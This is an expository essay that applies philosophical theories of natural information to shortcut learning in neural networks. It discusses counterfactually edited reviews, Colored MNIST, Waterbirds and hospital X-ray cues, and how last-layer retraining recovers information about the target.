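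Philosophers call such cases pre-emption. The horse seems to cause the answer, even though the answer would have been the same without it. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, says that almost everyone thinks these cases defeat the simple counterfactual theory, but defends a version that compares the cause with a specified alternative. For example, the answer depends on whether the picture shows a horse in a yard or a bare wall, even if it doesn't depend on whether the yard has a horse in it.

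The result is easier to accept for a theory of information. Cohen and Meskin discuss a thermometer that reads 70°F in a 70°F room, where an angel would have made it read 70°F had the room been colder or warmer. The reading is no guide to the temperature, even if the room's warmth produced it. They allow that it might carry the information that either the room is at 70°F or an angel changed the reading. Similarly, the answer "horse" can carry the information that the picture shows a horse or a stable yard. So removing the horse alone is the right test of whether the answer indicates a horse, but finding out which cues the network uses requires removing them together as well as separately.

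### Rewriting a text until its label changes

In text, an editor can replace the target by rewriting a few words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The new review had to be coherent, fit the opposite label and contain no unnecessary changes. Some editors replaced adjectives, some put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm, and some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

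Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews and tested them on both original and rewritten reviews. The classifiers included a support vector machine, which weighs individual words; a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions; and BERT, a larger network that other researchers had already trained on a lot of text.

| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewritten reviews | Possible share of pairs with both correct |
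|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 31.0–51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 35.0–55.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 69.6–82.2% |

The last column follows from the other two. A classifier that gets both versions of a positive review right answers "positive" and would not have done so if the editor had made the review negative, which is what Cohen and Meskin's conditional requires on this supposition. The Bi-LSTM was wrong on 20.7% of the originals and 44.3% of the rewritten reviews, so it got both versions right in between 35.0% of the pairs, if no pair contained two errors, and 55.7%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible.

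The classifiers had learned to use words that editors had no reason to change. In the original reviews, for example, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with criticism. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews, the Bi-LSTM still reached 60.2% accuracy, although the remaining text would have suited either label. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

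The result again depends on what we suppose. An editor who makes a favourable review of a romantic comedy negative leaves the film's genre alone. But we could also suppose that the reviewer had watched and disliked a different film, perhaps a horror film. The matching experiment uses new reviews from the same website, and the Bi-LSTM classifies 79.3% of them correctly.

Kaushik and colleagues also worked with pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A Bi-LSTM trained on more than 500,000 of the second sentences alone gave the right label for 69.0% of ordinary pairs. Editors then rewrote each first sentence twice, once for each of the other two labels. The second sentence stayed the same, so this classifier couldn't change its answer. Where it had been right before, it was now wrong both times, and where it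 had been wrong, it was now right exactly once. Its expected accuracy on the rewritten pairs is therefore

(1 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.155,

and the measured figure was 15.4%. The classifier's answer didn't depend at all on how the two sentences were related, although it was usually correct.

Language models can now do the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) used the same collection of sentence pairs. The phrase "nobody is" appears in 1,784 of the second sentences, and all of those pairs are labeled "contradiction". The people who wrote the sentences probably caused this, since the easiest way to contradict "a boy in a large pool" is to write that nobody is in a pool. GPT-5-mini changed the first sentence as little as possible to make another label correct, and Román Jaimes kept only the edits that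 a panel of language models unanimously approved.

He then tested a small network, ELECTRA, which labelled both versions correctly in 63.5% of the pairs of versions after ordinary training and 81.0% after further training that included such edits. Its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs was 89.4% before the further training. All 468 pairs of versions in the test contained phrases that strongly suggested one label, so the network would probably do better on a random selection.

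### Whether edited inputs are a fair test

An edit can change more than intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a paper on programs that score answers to users' questions, warns that improving one relevant property of an answer may also alter irrelevant ones. *iFlip* (2026) found that when language models made the edits, changing the label more reliably meant changing more of the text.

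Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell rewritten reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the rewritten reviews differ noticeably from ordinary ones. There is also more than one minimal way to reverse a review. When two people edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either changed, and only 16% in the longest reviews. A classifier might follow one editor's version and miss the other's.

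Still, odd wording can't be the main reason for the Bi-LSTM's poor results. After training on rewritten reviews, it scored 89.1% on new rewritten ones and only 62.5% on originals, so the rewritten reviews were easy enough to learn from. We would expect a model trained on either set to do poorly on the other if "horror" was associated with criticism in the originals and, because editors left it in place, with praise in the rewritten versions.

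*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images by asking whether a certain object was present. It compared images from which the object had been erased with images that never contained it. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. The table shows how often Qwen2-VL wrongly answered "yes" for everyday objects from the COCO photo collection.

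| Picture without the object | Usual surroundings present | Usual surroundings absent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Photograph with the object erased | 35.3% | 15.1% |

To erase an object, the researchers deleted the pieces of the image that contained it before the model processed them. Errors became much more common, which Hosseini and colleagues attribute to the model's unfamiliarity with such images. The model answered "yes" for 5.5% of completely black images. Clues left in the image may also contribute to the errors. A photograph that once contained a hydrant probably shows more of a hydrant's usual surroundings than other street scenes do, and the shape of the gap may reveal what was there.

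The surroundings affected the model's answers in both experiments, so their influence isn't merely a result of erasing objects. But the two methods give very different figures, so we can't say precisely how often the model would have answered "yes" without the object.

Natural photographs have a weakness too, because a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or worse lit than one in a street. For each kind of object, Hosseini and colleagues reported the surrounding feature with the largest effect out of as many as 32. Choosing the largest tends to exaggerate the average effect, though their comparison with a random baseline indicates that the effects are real.

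An unnatural picture can fairly test what the weights do, but it tests what the network would have done without the target only if the edit removes the target without adding a new signal. Otherwise, the network may be responding to something the researcher added. A simple check is to make the same kind of edit but keep the target, for example by cutting out the horse and pasting in another horse. If the answer still changes, the edit itself may be responsible.

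### Conjunctions, chains and shell games

Dretske's threshold of 1 ensures that a signal carrying the information that A and the information that B also carries the information that A and B. In 2008 Hilmi Demir objected that the counterfactual theory violates this principle.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how we understand the absence of "A and B". Suppose a classifier answers "riding" for a picture of a horse and a rider, and would have answered something else without the horse, or without the rider. It might still have answered "riding" for an empty arena, with both missing. But "A and B" is false if either is false. On Lewis's account, the most similar cases in which they are not both present are cases without the horse or cases without the rider, and in all of those the answer changes. So the principle holds for a single signal. Cohen and Meskin defended their theory in a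 reply the same year, and the standard logic supports them on this point.

Chains are a more serious problem. The Informational Turn's post points out that the definition conflicts with some apparently straightforward properties of information flow, including Dretske's xerox principle. Mueller gives a standard example of this failure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

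The same can happen with a tagged picture. Suppose the classifier would not have answered "horse" without the tag, and the photographer would have taken an untagged picture of a hurdle if the horse had not been there. The classifier might answer "horse" for that picture too. Its answer then carries information about the tag, and the tag carries information about the horse, but the answer carries no information about the horse.

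Mueller cites conditions under which such chains hold. Every path from the first thing to the last must pass through the middle one, and changing the first must be able to produce each state of the middle one. The hurdle breaks the condition about paths, because it gives the classifier a route to "horse" that bypasses the tag. So on the counterfactual theory too, we can infer information about the target from information about the cue only if the state depends on the target through that cue alone.

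Scarantino's objection, also from 2008, concerns Dretske's example of a peanut under one of four shells. One person has already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty, and another has not. Both then see that shell 3 is empty. Only the first person learns that the peanut is under shell 4. Dretske explains this by the difference in what they already knew. Cohen and Meskin say that both receive the information that the peanut is under shell 4, and that the first person can use it because they saw that shells 1 and 2 were empty.

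On their theory, this is right only if shell 3 would not have been empty had the peanut not been under shell 4. But the peanut might have been under shell 1 or shell 2, leaving shell 3 empty. Scarantino complains that the theory doesn't settle what would make the conditional true or false. He concludes that it fails to recognise genuine cases in which a signal transmits information.

Cohen and Meskin's 2008 reply defends the theory against him as well. Their original paper had already addressed a related worry, that people judge counterfactuals differently in different contexts. They answered that there can still be a fact about which counterfactuals are true, whatever people think. They may be right, but this doesn't help us find the fact. The conditional would plausibly be true if whoever hid the peanut had hesitated between shells 3 and 4, but if they chose among the four at random, it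 is hard to see what could settle whether it is true. The tagged photograph raises the same difficulty until we know what else the photographer might have done.

Scarantino's own probabilistic theory doesn't need the conditional. Suppose the peanut is equally likely to be under each shell. For someone who hasn't looked under the other shells, finding shell 3 empty raises the probability that the peanut is under shell 4 from 1/4 to 1/3. For someone who already knows that shells 1 and 2 are empty, it raises the probability from 1/2 to 1. We can work out both figures without deciding where the peanut would have been otherwise, but we have to say which possibilities are open and how likely each is.

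## Choosing the domain and measuring the information

In a shell game, we can decide how likely each possibility is, but for photographs of horses or X-rays of lungs we usually have to guess. Colored MNIST is an exception. Researchers made it to study shortcuts by coloring the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and choosing how often each cue would agree with the answer, so we can calculate exactly how much information each cue carries.

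### What colour and shape reveal about the label

A program prepares the pictures as follows:

1. It labels each digit "low" if it is 0 to 4 and "high" if it is 5 to 9.
2. It switches the label for a random quarter of the digits.
3. It colours each digit according to its final label, say red for low and green for high, but gives a certain share of them the wrong colour.

That share is 10% in one training environment, 20% in another and 90% in the test environment. (An environment is a source of data with its own distribution.) Colour therefore agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the pictures, while shape agrees in 75% of them in all three environments. A network that relies on colour, as networks usually do after ordinary training, does well in both training environments but badly in the test environment.

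We can take the final label as the target and suppose that both labels are equally likely, which is nearly true of the real collection. Imagine a network with one state that copies the colour and another that copies the shape. In the 90% environment, the probability that a red digit has the label "low" is

P(low | red) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Mutual information measures how much a state reduces our uncertainty about the label on average. Two equally likely labels leave us with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the state gives one label a probability of p, the remaining uncertainty is

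H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

and the mutual information is 1 − H(p). For p = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Pointwise information concerns a single state and a single label:

log₂ [P(label | state) / P(label)].

It is positive if the state makes the label more probable and negative if the state makes it less probable. In the table, the "suggested" label is the one that usually goes with the cue in training, such as "low" for red.

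| Cue and environment | Probability of the suggested label | Mutual information (bits) | Pointwise information about the suggested label | Pointwise information about the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 90% environment | 0.90 | 0.53 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Colour, 80% environment | 0.80 | 0.28 | +0.68 | −1.32 |
| Colour, test environment | 0.10 | 0.53 | −2.32 | +0.85 |
| Shape, all environments | 0.75 | 0.19 | +0.58 | −1.00 |

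Colour carries 0.53 bits about the label in both the 90% environment and the test, because H(0.9) = H(0.1). Yet colour misleads the network in the test. Mutual information measures what someone could learn from colour if they knew how it was related to the label in that environment. In the test, such a person would take a red digit to be high, and would be right 90% of the time. A trained network can't adjust to the changed relationship, because its weights are fixed.

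We can also calculate what a fixed reading costs. Suppose a receiver always treats a red digit as 90% likely to be low and a green one as 90% likely to be high. We score each picture as log₂(q / 0.5), where q is the probability that the receiver gave to the true label. The average score is +0.53 bits in the 90% environment, but in the test it is

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × (−2.32) ≈ −2.0 bits.

The receiver would have done better to ignore the pictures. A receiver that relied on shape in the same way, with a probability of 75%, would average +0.19 bits in every environment. But colour has more mutual information than shape in all three environments, including the test, so choosing a cue by mutual information alone would mean choosing colour.

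Scarantino points out a related weakness in Dretske's own formula for the information in a single signal. The formula takes the information an event generates, −log₂ P(event), and subtracts the uncertainty about the source that remains after the signal. For a red digit in the 90% environment, this gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label "low", but also 0.53 bits about the label "high", which red makes much less likely. The formula can't distinguish the two labels because the remaining uncertainty is an average over both. Scarantino prefers the pointwise measure, which goes back to a 1961 book by Robert Fano. The average of this measure over all pairs of state and label equals the mutual information.

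### Local correlations that persist for a reason

On Dretske's definition, neither state carries the information that the label is low, because no probability in the table reaches 1. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* lists critics who find this threshold too strict, including Peter Godfrey-Smith (in 1992), Suppes, and Cohen and Meskin. People and animals do seem to learn from imperfect associations.

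Shea (2008) cites Godfrey-Smith for a related point about predators. Being eaten is so harmful that an animal benefits from acting on signs that merely make a predator more likely. Suppose that fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and being caught is as bad as losing 1,000. If a rustle raises the chance of being caught from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an animal that ignores it loses the equivalent of 10 units on average. The animal should flee, although 99 rustles in 100 are harmless.

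Ruth Millikan argued in *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) that information in Dretske's original sense can give animals little of the knowledge they need. She proposed a softer kind, which she later called local information. A sign carries it if signs of that type correlate with what they indicate, and the correlation extends through a period or across a locality for a reason "grounded in natural necessity". The correlation can be imperfect and can hold in only one place. It can also involve a particular individual, as when a certain face indicates a baby's mother. The face will still indicate her next year because people's features change slowly.

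According to Stegmann, Millikan accepts two kinds of reason. One thing may cause the other, directly or indirectly, or two causally independent courses of events may run in parallel. Some marine bacteria rely on the second kind. They swim towards magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere leads them down to water with little oxygen, though the magnetic field doesn't cause the low oxygen.

This second kind of reason matters for hospital signs. A hospital's scanners and its mix of patients may have nothing to do with each other, but if both stay the same, the look of an X-ray will still indicate how likely pneumonia is. The telephones in Dretske's story differ because nothing keeps the two callers' habits matched. The boundary isn't sharp, though, since the calls would also run in parallel if the callers happened to have matching fixed routines.

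Millikan also requires the correlation to be strong enough to have influenced how the sign is used, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann observes that this makes local information depend on the user's history. In the horse photographs, the tag would then be a local sign for the Fisher vector classifier, which learned to use it, but hardly for the neural network, which made little use of it.

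### One reason within a region

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adapts Millikan's definition and drops the appeal to past use. An item a in state F carries "exploitable correlational information" about an item b being in state G if, for a in some region and b in some region,

P(b is G | a is F) > P(b is G)

for a univocal reason, meaning a single reason that covers all the cases. F can also carry information by making G less probable throughout. A region may be a place and a period, but it may also be a species, one person's adolescence or some other collection.

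Shea illustrates the need for a single reason with an example about food. Suppose a particular shade of green on meat indicates harmful bacteria. Someone eats such meat, falls ill and then avoids everything of that colour, including some vegetables. Suppose the same green in leaves happens to indicate a toxin that protects the plant from being eaten. The person is right to avoid the leaves, but only by luck, because the reason green indicates danger in meat has nothing to do with plants.

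A network could be lucky in the same way. At one hospital, it might learn to associate a style of X-ray marker with pneumonia because the intensive-care unit used that style. At another hospital, a clinic for elderly patients might happen to use the same style. The network would then do well at both hospitals, even though the marker was linked to pneumonia for a different reason at each. A good score on outside data is therefore weaker evidence than it looks until we know why the cue worked there.

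A single reason can also cover cases nobody has observed. Someone who has counted the rings of a few young trees can correctly infer that a tree with forty-two rings is forty-two years old, even if they have never seen that many, because the same yearly growth produces every ring.

In Colored MNIST, colour carries exploitable information about the label across the two training environments, since red raises the probability of "low" in both. It doesn't carry this information across a region that also includes the test environment, because red lowers the probability there, and Shea requires the probability to rise throughout the region or fall throughout it. Shape carries exploitable information about the label across all three environments.

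The same program derived the label from the digit and set the colour to match the label, so both cues' links to the label have the same kind of origin. Shape is one of the label's causes, and colour is an effect of the label. Shape is the better cue because its link to the label stays the same across environments.

### Raising the probability without a law

Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a simpler condition in 2010. A signal s being F carries information about an object o being G when

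P(o is G | s is F) > P(o is G | s is not F).

Stegmann notes that one thing can often occur with another without raising its probability. If 70% of the people with a certain marker on their X-ray have pneumonia, but so do 70% of the people without it, the marker doesn't raise the probability of pneumonia. The probability-raising condition also doesn't require a reason for the correlation, so a coincidence can satisfy it.

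Scarantino and Piccinini also say that signals carry information about what they *reliably* correlate with, by which they partly mean that users can count on the correlation in some range of future and counterfactual circumstances. In Stegmann's example, footprints in a forest might make it 94% more likely that quails live there, but the increase would be much smaller if the forest also had pheasants with similar feet. He concludes that a full statement of the theory would mention the range of circumstances as well as the size of the increase. On that fuller version, colour in Colored MNIST is a strong but unreliable signal, while shape is a weaker one that holds in all three environments.

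In 2015, Scarantino separated these ideas and admitted that his earlier work had not been especially clear about them. A signal r being G now carries incremental information about s being F if

P(s is F | r is G and d) ≠ P(s is F | d),

where d stands for background data, which may or may not be known to anyone. A signal can therefore carry negative information by making something less likely. The probability on the left is the signal's degree of overall support. Dretske had combined the two, because his definition asks the signal to raise the probability and also to raise it all the way to 1.

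The pneumonia experiment shows why we should distinguish pointwise information from overall support. In one of the sets that Zech and colleagues assembled, 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with 5% of all patients in the set. A state that indicates Mount Sinai therefore carries log₂(9.9/5) ≈ 0.99 bits of pointwise information about pneumonia, almost doubling its probability. The overall support is still only 9.9%, so the state does not carry the information *that* the patient has pneumonia.

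Scarantino does not require a lawful or other stable reason. He considers the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a pocket in which all the coins happen to be silver. If your background data include this fact, you can infer that a coin is silver when you learn that it is in the pocket. But putting a copper coin in the pocket would not make it silver, and next week's coins may be different. Scarantino says that people who require a reason have confused what information is with when signals transmit it reliably.

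This seems right about the coin, but it is little help to someone who wants to use a network on new cases. If a cue matched the labels in a finished dataset by luck, it would carry information about those labels to a receiver who knew about the match, but none about the next picture. Scarantino allows that we may need reliability again to explain how information gives rise to representation, which is the question people first turned to lawful information to answer.

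Scarantino's theory also needs a probability for single events. Millikan objects that a bomb's fizzing can be a sign that it will explode even if nothing like it has happened before, so there may be no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Scarantino replies that the relevant probability is the degree of belief that would be rational given the signal and the data. Kraemer (2015) argues instead, in *Natural probabilistic information*, that only sequences of signs carry information with a probabilistic content. On this view, a thousand red digits from the 90% environment might carry the information that about 900 have the label "low", but a single red digit would carry no information about how probable its label is.

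### Keeping law and truth

Baker defends a view closer to Dretske's, on which information is both lawful and true. He argues that philosophers who dropped the truth requirement were trying to fix a problem caused by the lawfulness requirement, which is that Dretske's theory counts too few signals as carrying information. Someone who finds the theory too strict can therefore reconsider what counts as lawful without allowing information to be false.

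Suppose a digit in the 90% environment is red but labelled "high". Red still made "low" more probable, so Scarantino says the state carried positive information *about* the label being low. He agrees with Dretske that it can't have carried the information *that* the label was low. The disagreement over truth is therefore partly about how to use the word "information", and both sides can accept the same probabilities.

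It isn't entirely verbal, though. In Scarantino's example, fever raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99 and that of flu from 0.1 to only 0.1001, and the patient turns out to have flu. A later theory of Millikan's requires a non-accidental pattern and truth, so under it the fever is a sign of flu and not of measles, although nobody could have learned from the fever that the patient had flu. This shows that truth and a weak connection aren't enough. Baker could avoid this problem by requiring a stronger lawful connection, but then the theory would again exclude many everyday signals.

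On Baker's view, a network's output can fail to carry the information its label expresses either because it is wrong or because it is right only by coincidence, with no lawful connection to the target. A test score does not separate these two faults. Scarantino's theory describes both with probabilities, so it is easier to calculate with but less useful for explaining what went wrong.

### Which cases to count

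All of these theories except the most literal version of Dretske's take their probabilities from a set of cases. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing that set the reference-class problem. Millikan raises it with the bacteria. If we count only those in the northern hemisphere, magnetic north is an excellent sign of water with little oxygen. If we count bacteria in all the oceans, it is a poor sign, because in the southern hemisphere there is less oxygen towards the south. We could equally count only the bacteria inside a star-shaped patch of sea and get yet another figure.

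The choice can remove the information in Colored MNIST completely. The next table assumes equal numbers of pictures from each environment.

| Pictures counted | Share of red digits with the label "low" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% environment | 90% | 0.53 |
| Both training environments | 85% | 0.39 |
| All three environments | 60% | 0.03 |
| 90% environment and test environment | 50% | 0 |

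In the bottom row, colour is useless to anyone who doesn't know which environment a picture came from. If the receiver does know, colour again carries 0.53 bits, because red means "low" in one environment and "high" in the other. Scarantino would treat the environment as part of the background data. He holds that whether two things correlate depends on the background data, but that the answer is objective once we fix those data, just as a car has an objective speed relative to an observer.

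The training set is the easiest domain to choose. One of Millikan's later suggestions would support this choice, since it limits the relevant cases to those that the animal or its species has actually sampled. A network's nearest equivalent is its training examples, which explain why it came to respond to colour. But a finished set of examples can't show whether a correlation will last. In Dretske's story, Herman's children all have measles by coincidence. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* suggests supposing that Alice is his only child, in which case 100% of his children have measles but the figure describes only one girl.

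Millikan's earlier answer, as Shea explains in his review of her work, was that the domain extends as far as the reason for the correlation does. An animal can then benefit from the sign if it has some rough way of staying within those limits, such as living there. For the pneumonia network, the domain would be the two hospitals for as long as their equipment and patients stayed the same. This is better than limiting the domain to whatever data we have, because it depends on facts we can investigate.

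But we can describe a reason in more or less detail. "The program chooses colours according to the labels" is true in all three environments of Colored MNIST, whereas "the program usually gives low digits the colour red" is true only in training. If we chose the broader description, the domain would include the test, where the correlation reverses. Shea's requirement that the probability change in the same direction throughout rules out that domain, but many overlapping regions still meet it. Millikan later gave up local information, partly because of reference classes, and said in her 2007 reply to Shea that she had previously stated the idea only in a confusing way.

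Shea says that the region in which to measure a correlation depends on what we want to explain. To explain why a system came to behave as it does, we need the correlation in the region where learning or evolution shaped the behaviour, which for a network is the source of its training data. To predict whether the behaviour will succeed, we need the correlation in the region where the system will operate, which for a network is the place of deployment.

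This answer seems the most useful because it gives the engineer and the doctor different questions to ask. An engineer who wants to know why the network responds to a hospital's marker should look at the training hospitals. A doctor at a third hospital should ask what the marker indicates there, and a high figure from the training hospitals doesn't establish that. One can say that the state carries information about pneumonia and the other that it doesn't, without contradiction, as long as each names the hospitals.

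It also fits Baker's conclusion that a theory of natural information can't resolve the ambiguity of reference classes by itself. Greif, in *Environments of Intelligence*, argues that we must also consider the receiver's needs. An animal that could die from a single mistake needs nearly perfect signs, while one that can tolerate 95% false alarms can use much less reliable ones. Similarly, a program that sorts holiday photographs can use a cue that would be dangerous in an emergency department.

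### When holding conditions fixed becomes trivial

Someone might defend shortcuts by appealing to Dretske's channel conditions. They could argue that a colour state carries information about the label while the training conditions hold, and that the test environment breaks those conditions, as moving the thermometer to the garden did.

Suppose we apply this reply to the 90% environment and hold fixed everything that seems stable, including the network's weights, the program that colours the digits and its 10% error rate. A red digit still has only a 0.9 probability of being low. To reach 1, we would also have to hold fixed that the program coloured this particular digit correctly. But the correct colour is just the one that agrees with the label, so we would be assuming the agreement that the conditions were supposed to support. Any cue, even one that agreed with the label half the time,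 could pass such a test if we counted only the pictures where it agreed.

Greif makes a similar point about tossing a coin. Over a long series of tosses, a fair coin lands heads half the time. We can get a probability of 1 by restricting the reference class to a single toss whose result we have already seen. He says Dretske's threshold can be met only if we make the class narrow enough to allow just one outcome.

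The reply also fails if the conditions already determine the target. For example, if we hold fixed that the photographer takes only pictures of horses, the tag adds no information.

A better condition for the tagged photographs would be that only one collection uses the tag and that it publishes only pictures of horses. This condition leaves open whether a given photograph shows a horse, and we could check it without inspecting the photograph, by asking the people who run the collection what they publish. If the condition holds, the probability that a tagged photograph shows a horse is 1, so the tag carries information about horses even by Dretske's strict standard. The researchers who pasted the tag onto a sports car would then be like the prankster who interferes with a good instrument.

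A useful channel condition leaves the target open, and we can establish that it holds without checking whether cue and target agree in each case. It must also hold where people intend to use the network. Greif describes birds for which a certain pattern of light reliably indicated an open flight path before people invented glass windows. Afterwards, the same pattern could also mean a sheet of glass. The birds had real information before the change, but near a city we can no longer treat the absence of glass as a fixed condition. Likewise, once people know that a classifier responds to a tag, we can't assume that nobody will add one to a different picture.

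The hospital signs fail Dretske's test for another reason, which is that most patients at Mount Sinai didn't have pneumonia. "The X-ray comes from one of these two hospitals" is a good condition, since we can check it without diagnosing anyone and it leaves the diagnosis open. But no reasonable condition of this kind brings the probability of pneumonia near 1, so the channel-conditions reply can only show that the signs carry information in one of the weaker senses.

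### Five cues and six theories

The theories agree about shortcuts more often than their definitions suggest. All six allow that the texture of elephant skin can carry information, at least where no bark or rock produces the same state in the network. If the moon's phase matched air pollution by chance in one sample, the theories that require a reason for a match do not count the phase as a sign of pollution. Scarantino accepts the match for days within that sample if the background data report it.

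The accounts differ most over the hospital sign. It meets Millikan's condition if stable equipment and a stable mix of patients count as parallel courses of events. It is less clear whether it meets Shea's, because one fact explains how the X-rays look and another explains the amount of disease, and the two may not count as a single reason.

The verdicts below apply the definitions to cases that their authors did not discuss. For Millikan's local information, we assume that training has made use of the cue. We leave out the counterfactual theory because its verdict depends on what we suppose would have replaced the target in each picture.

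| Theory | Chance correlation: moon and pollution in one sample | Watermark: tag and horse | Hospital sign: Mount Sinai X-ray and pneumonia | Background: grass and cow | Texture: wrinkled grey skin and elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No | Yes, if only a collection of horse pictures uses the tag | No, the probability is far below 1 | No, other animals graze too | Yes, where nothing else produces the same state |
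| Millikan's local information | No | Yes, while the collection keeps its practice | Yes, at the hospitals studied | Yes, where cows graze | Yes |
| Shea | No | Yes, among pictures that the practice covers | Doubtful, since there may be no single reason | Yes, where cows graze | Yes |
| Scarantino and Piccinini | Yes by the formula, no if the correlation must be reliable | Yes, but reliable only while the practice lasts | Yes, but reliable only at the hospitals studied | Yes, with moderate reliability | Yes, with high reliability |
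| Scarantino (2015) | Yes, for days in the sample | Yes, relative to data about the collection | Yes, relative to data about the two hospitals | Yes, relative to data about where cows live | Yes |
| Baker | No | Only if the collection's practice counts as lawful and a horse is present | Only if the hospitals' circumstances count as lawful and the patient is ill | Only if grazing habits count as lawful and a cow is present | Yes, if the link is lawful and an elephant is present |

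## Information a network carries and information it uses

Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the final layer turns the last set of activations into an answer. The answer can't carry more information about the picture than those activations do, but it can carry much less, because it may be a choice between two labels while the layer before it may have thousands of units. A network whose answers follow a shortcut may therefore still carry information about the target in its earlier layers.

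### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds image dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Many researchers have since used it to study shortcuts. The team cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Each background showed either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures.

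| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of these pictures and wrong for all 240 exceptions. In the test pictures, half of each kind of bird appear on each background. Researchers usually report accuracy for the worst of the four bird-and-background groups, because the average, weighted by the training proportions, hides failures in the small groups.

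Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On the test pictures it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. A rule based on the background alone would have scored 0% on that group, so the network was using the bird to some extent.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked how much such networks had learned about the birds. They trained ResNet-50s on several versions of the pictures and tested each network on pictures with and without backgrounds.

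| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without the backgrounds, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one in the third row, whose training images included no birds on the wrong background.

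The last row shows that a low score in the worst group isn't always due to a shortcut learned from the training pictures. That network's training pictures had only grey backgrounds, yet it did about as badly on ordinary backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% version. It may have done badly because the backgrounds were unfamiliar, or because it may have learned to associate water with certain birds during its earlier training on ImageNet.

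Kirichenko and colleagues then took networks trained in the ordinary way on the 95% version and retrained only the last layer:

1. They threw away the last layer and kept every earlier weight fixed.
2. They chose a small set of other pictures with equal numbers from all four groups.
3. They fitted a new last layer to the activations that these pictures produced.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as for the network trained on balanced pictures from the start. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background had helped the network classify pictures in the large groups.

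A new last layer can only multiply the existing activations by new weights and add them up, so the activations must already have carried the information about the birds in a form a weighted sum could extract. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for each label was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a gull adds 2 points to "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the network outputs "landbird" even though its activations carry information about the gull. Retraining the last layer reduces the weight of the forest.

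These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so much of their information about birds may have come from that earlier training. An experiment on networks without pretraining suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the target, which was harder to recognise, in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A new classifier could still identify the target accurately from the activations if it was a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or dress. The classifier did much worse if the target was a photograph of a car or truck, unless the training pictures had included a few in which the halves disagreed. So networks sometimes fail to represent the target well.

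The recovery was also partial for texture. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such pictures.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give a way to separate what a new classifier can repair from what the earlier layers have lost. Let e(early, last) be the error on clean test pictures, in which the cue is no guide to the target. S marks a part of the network trained on pictures with the shortcut, and C marks a part trained on clean ones. The damage done by the shortcut is then

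e(S, S) − e(C, C) = [e(S, S) − e(S, C)] + [e(S, C) − e(C, C)].

If e(S, S) were 40%, e(S, C) 22% and e(C, C) 10%, a clean last layer would remove 18 of the 30 percentage points between e(S, S) and e(C, C). The other 12 would remain because the early layers no longer provided some features of the target.

Tsoy and Konstantinov applied this idea to networks divided into six blocks, using Waterbirds, celebrity portraits and small photographs with a digit blended into one corner. No single block caused all the damage. The early blocks contributed to it mostly by encoding the cue, and the later blocks mostly by losing features of the target. The pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network, so the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds doesn't show that shortcuts generally lie in the last layer.

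### Carried, usable and used

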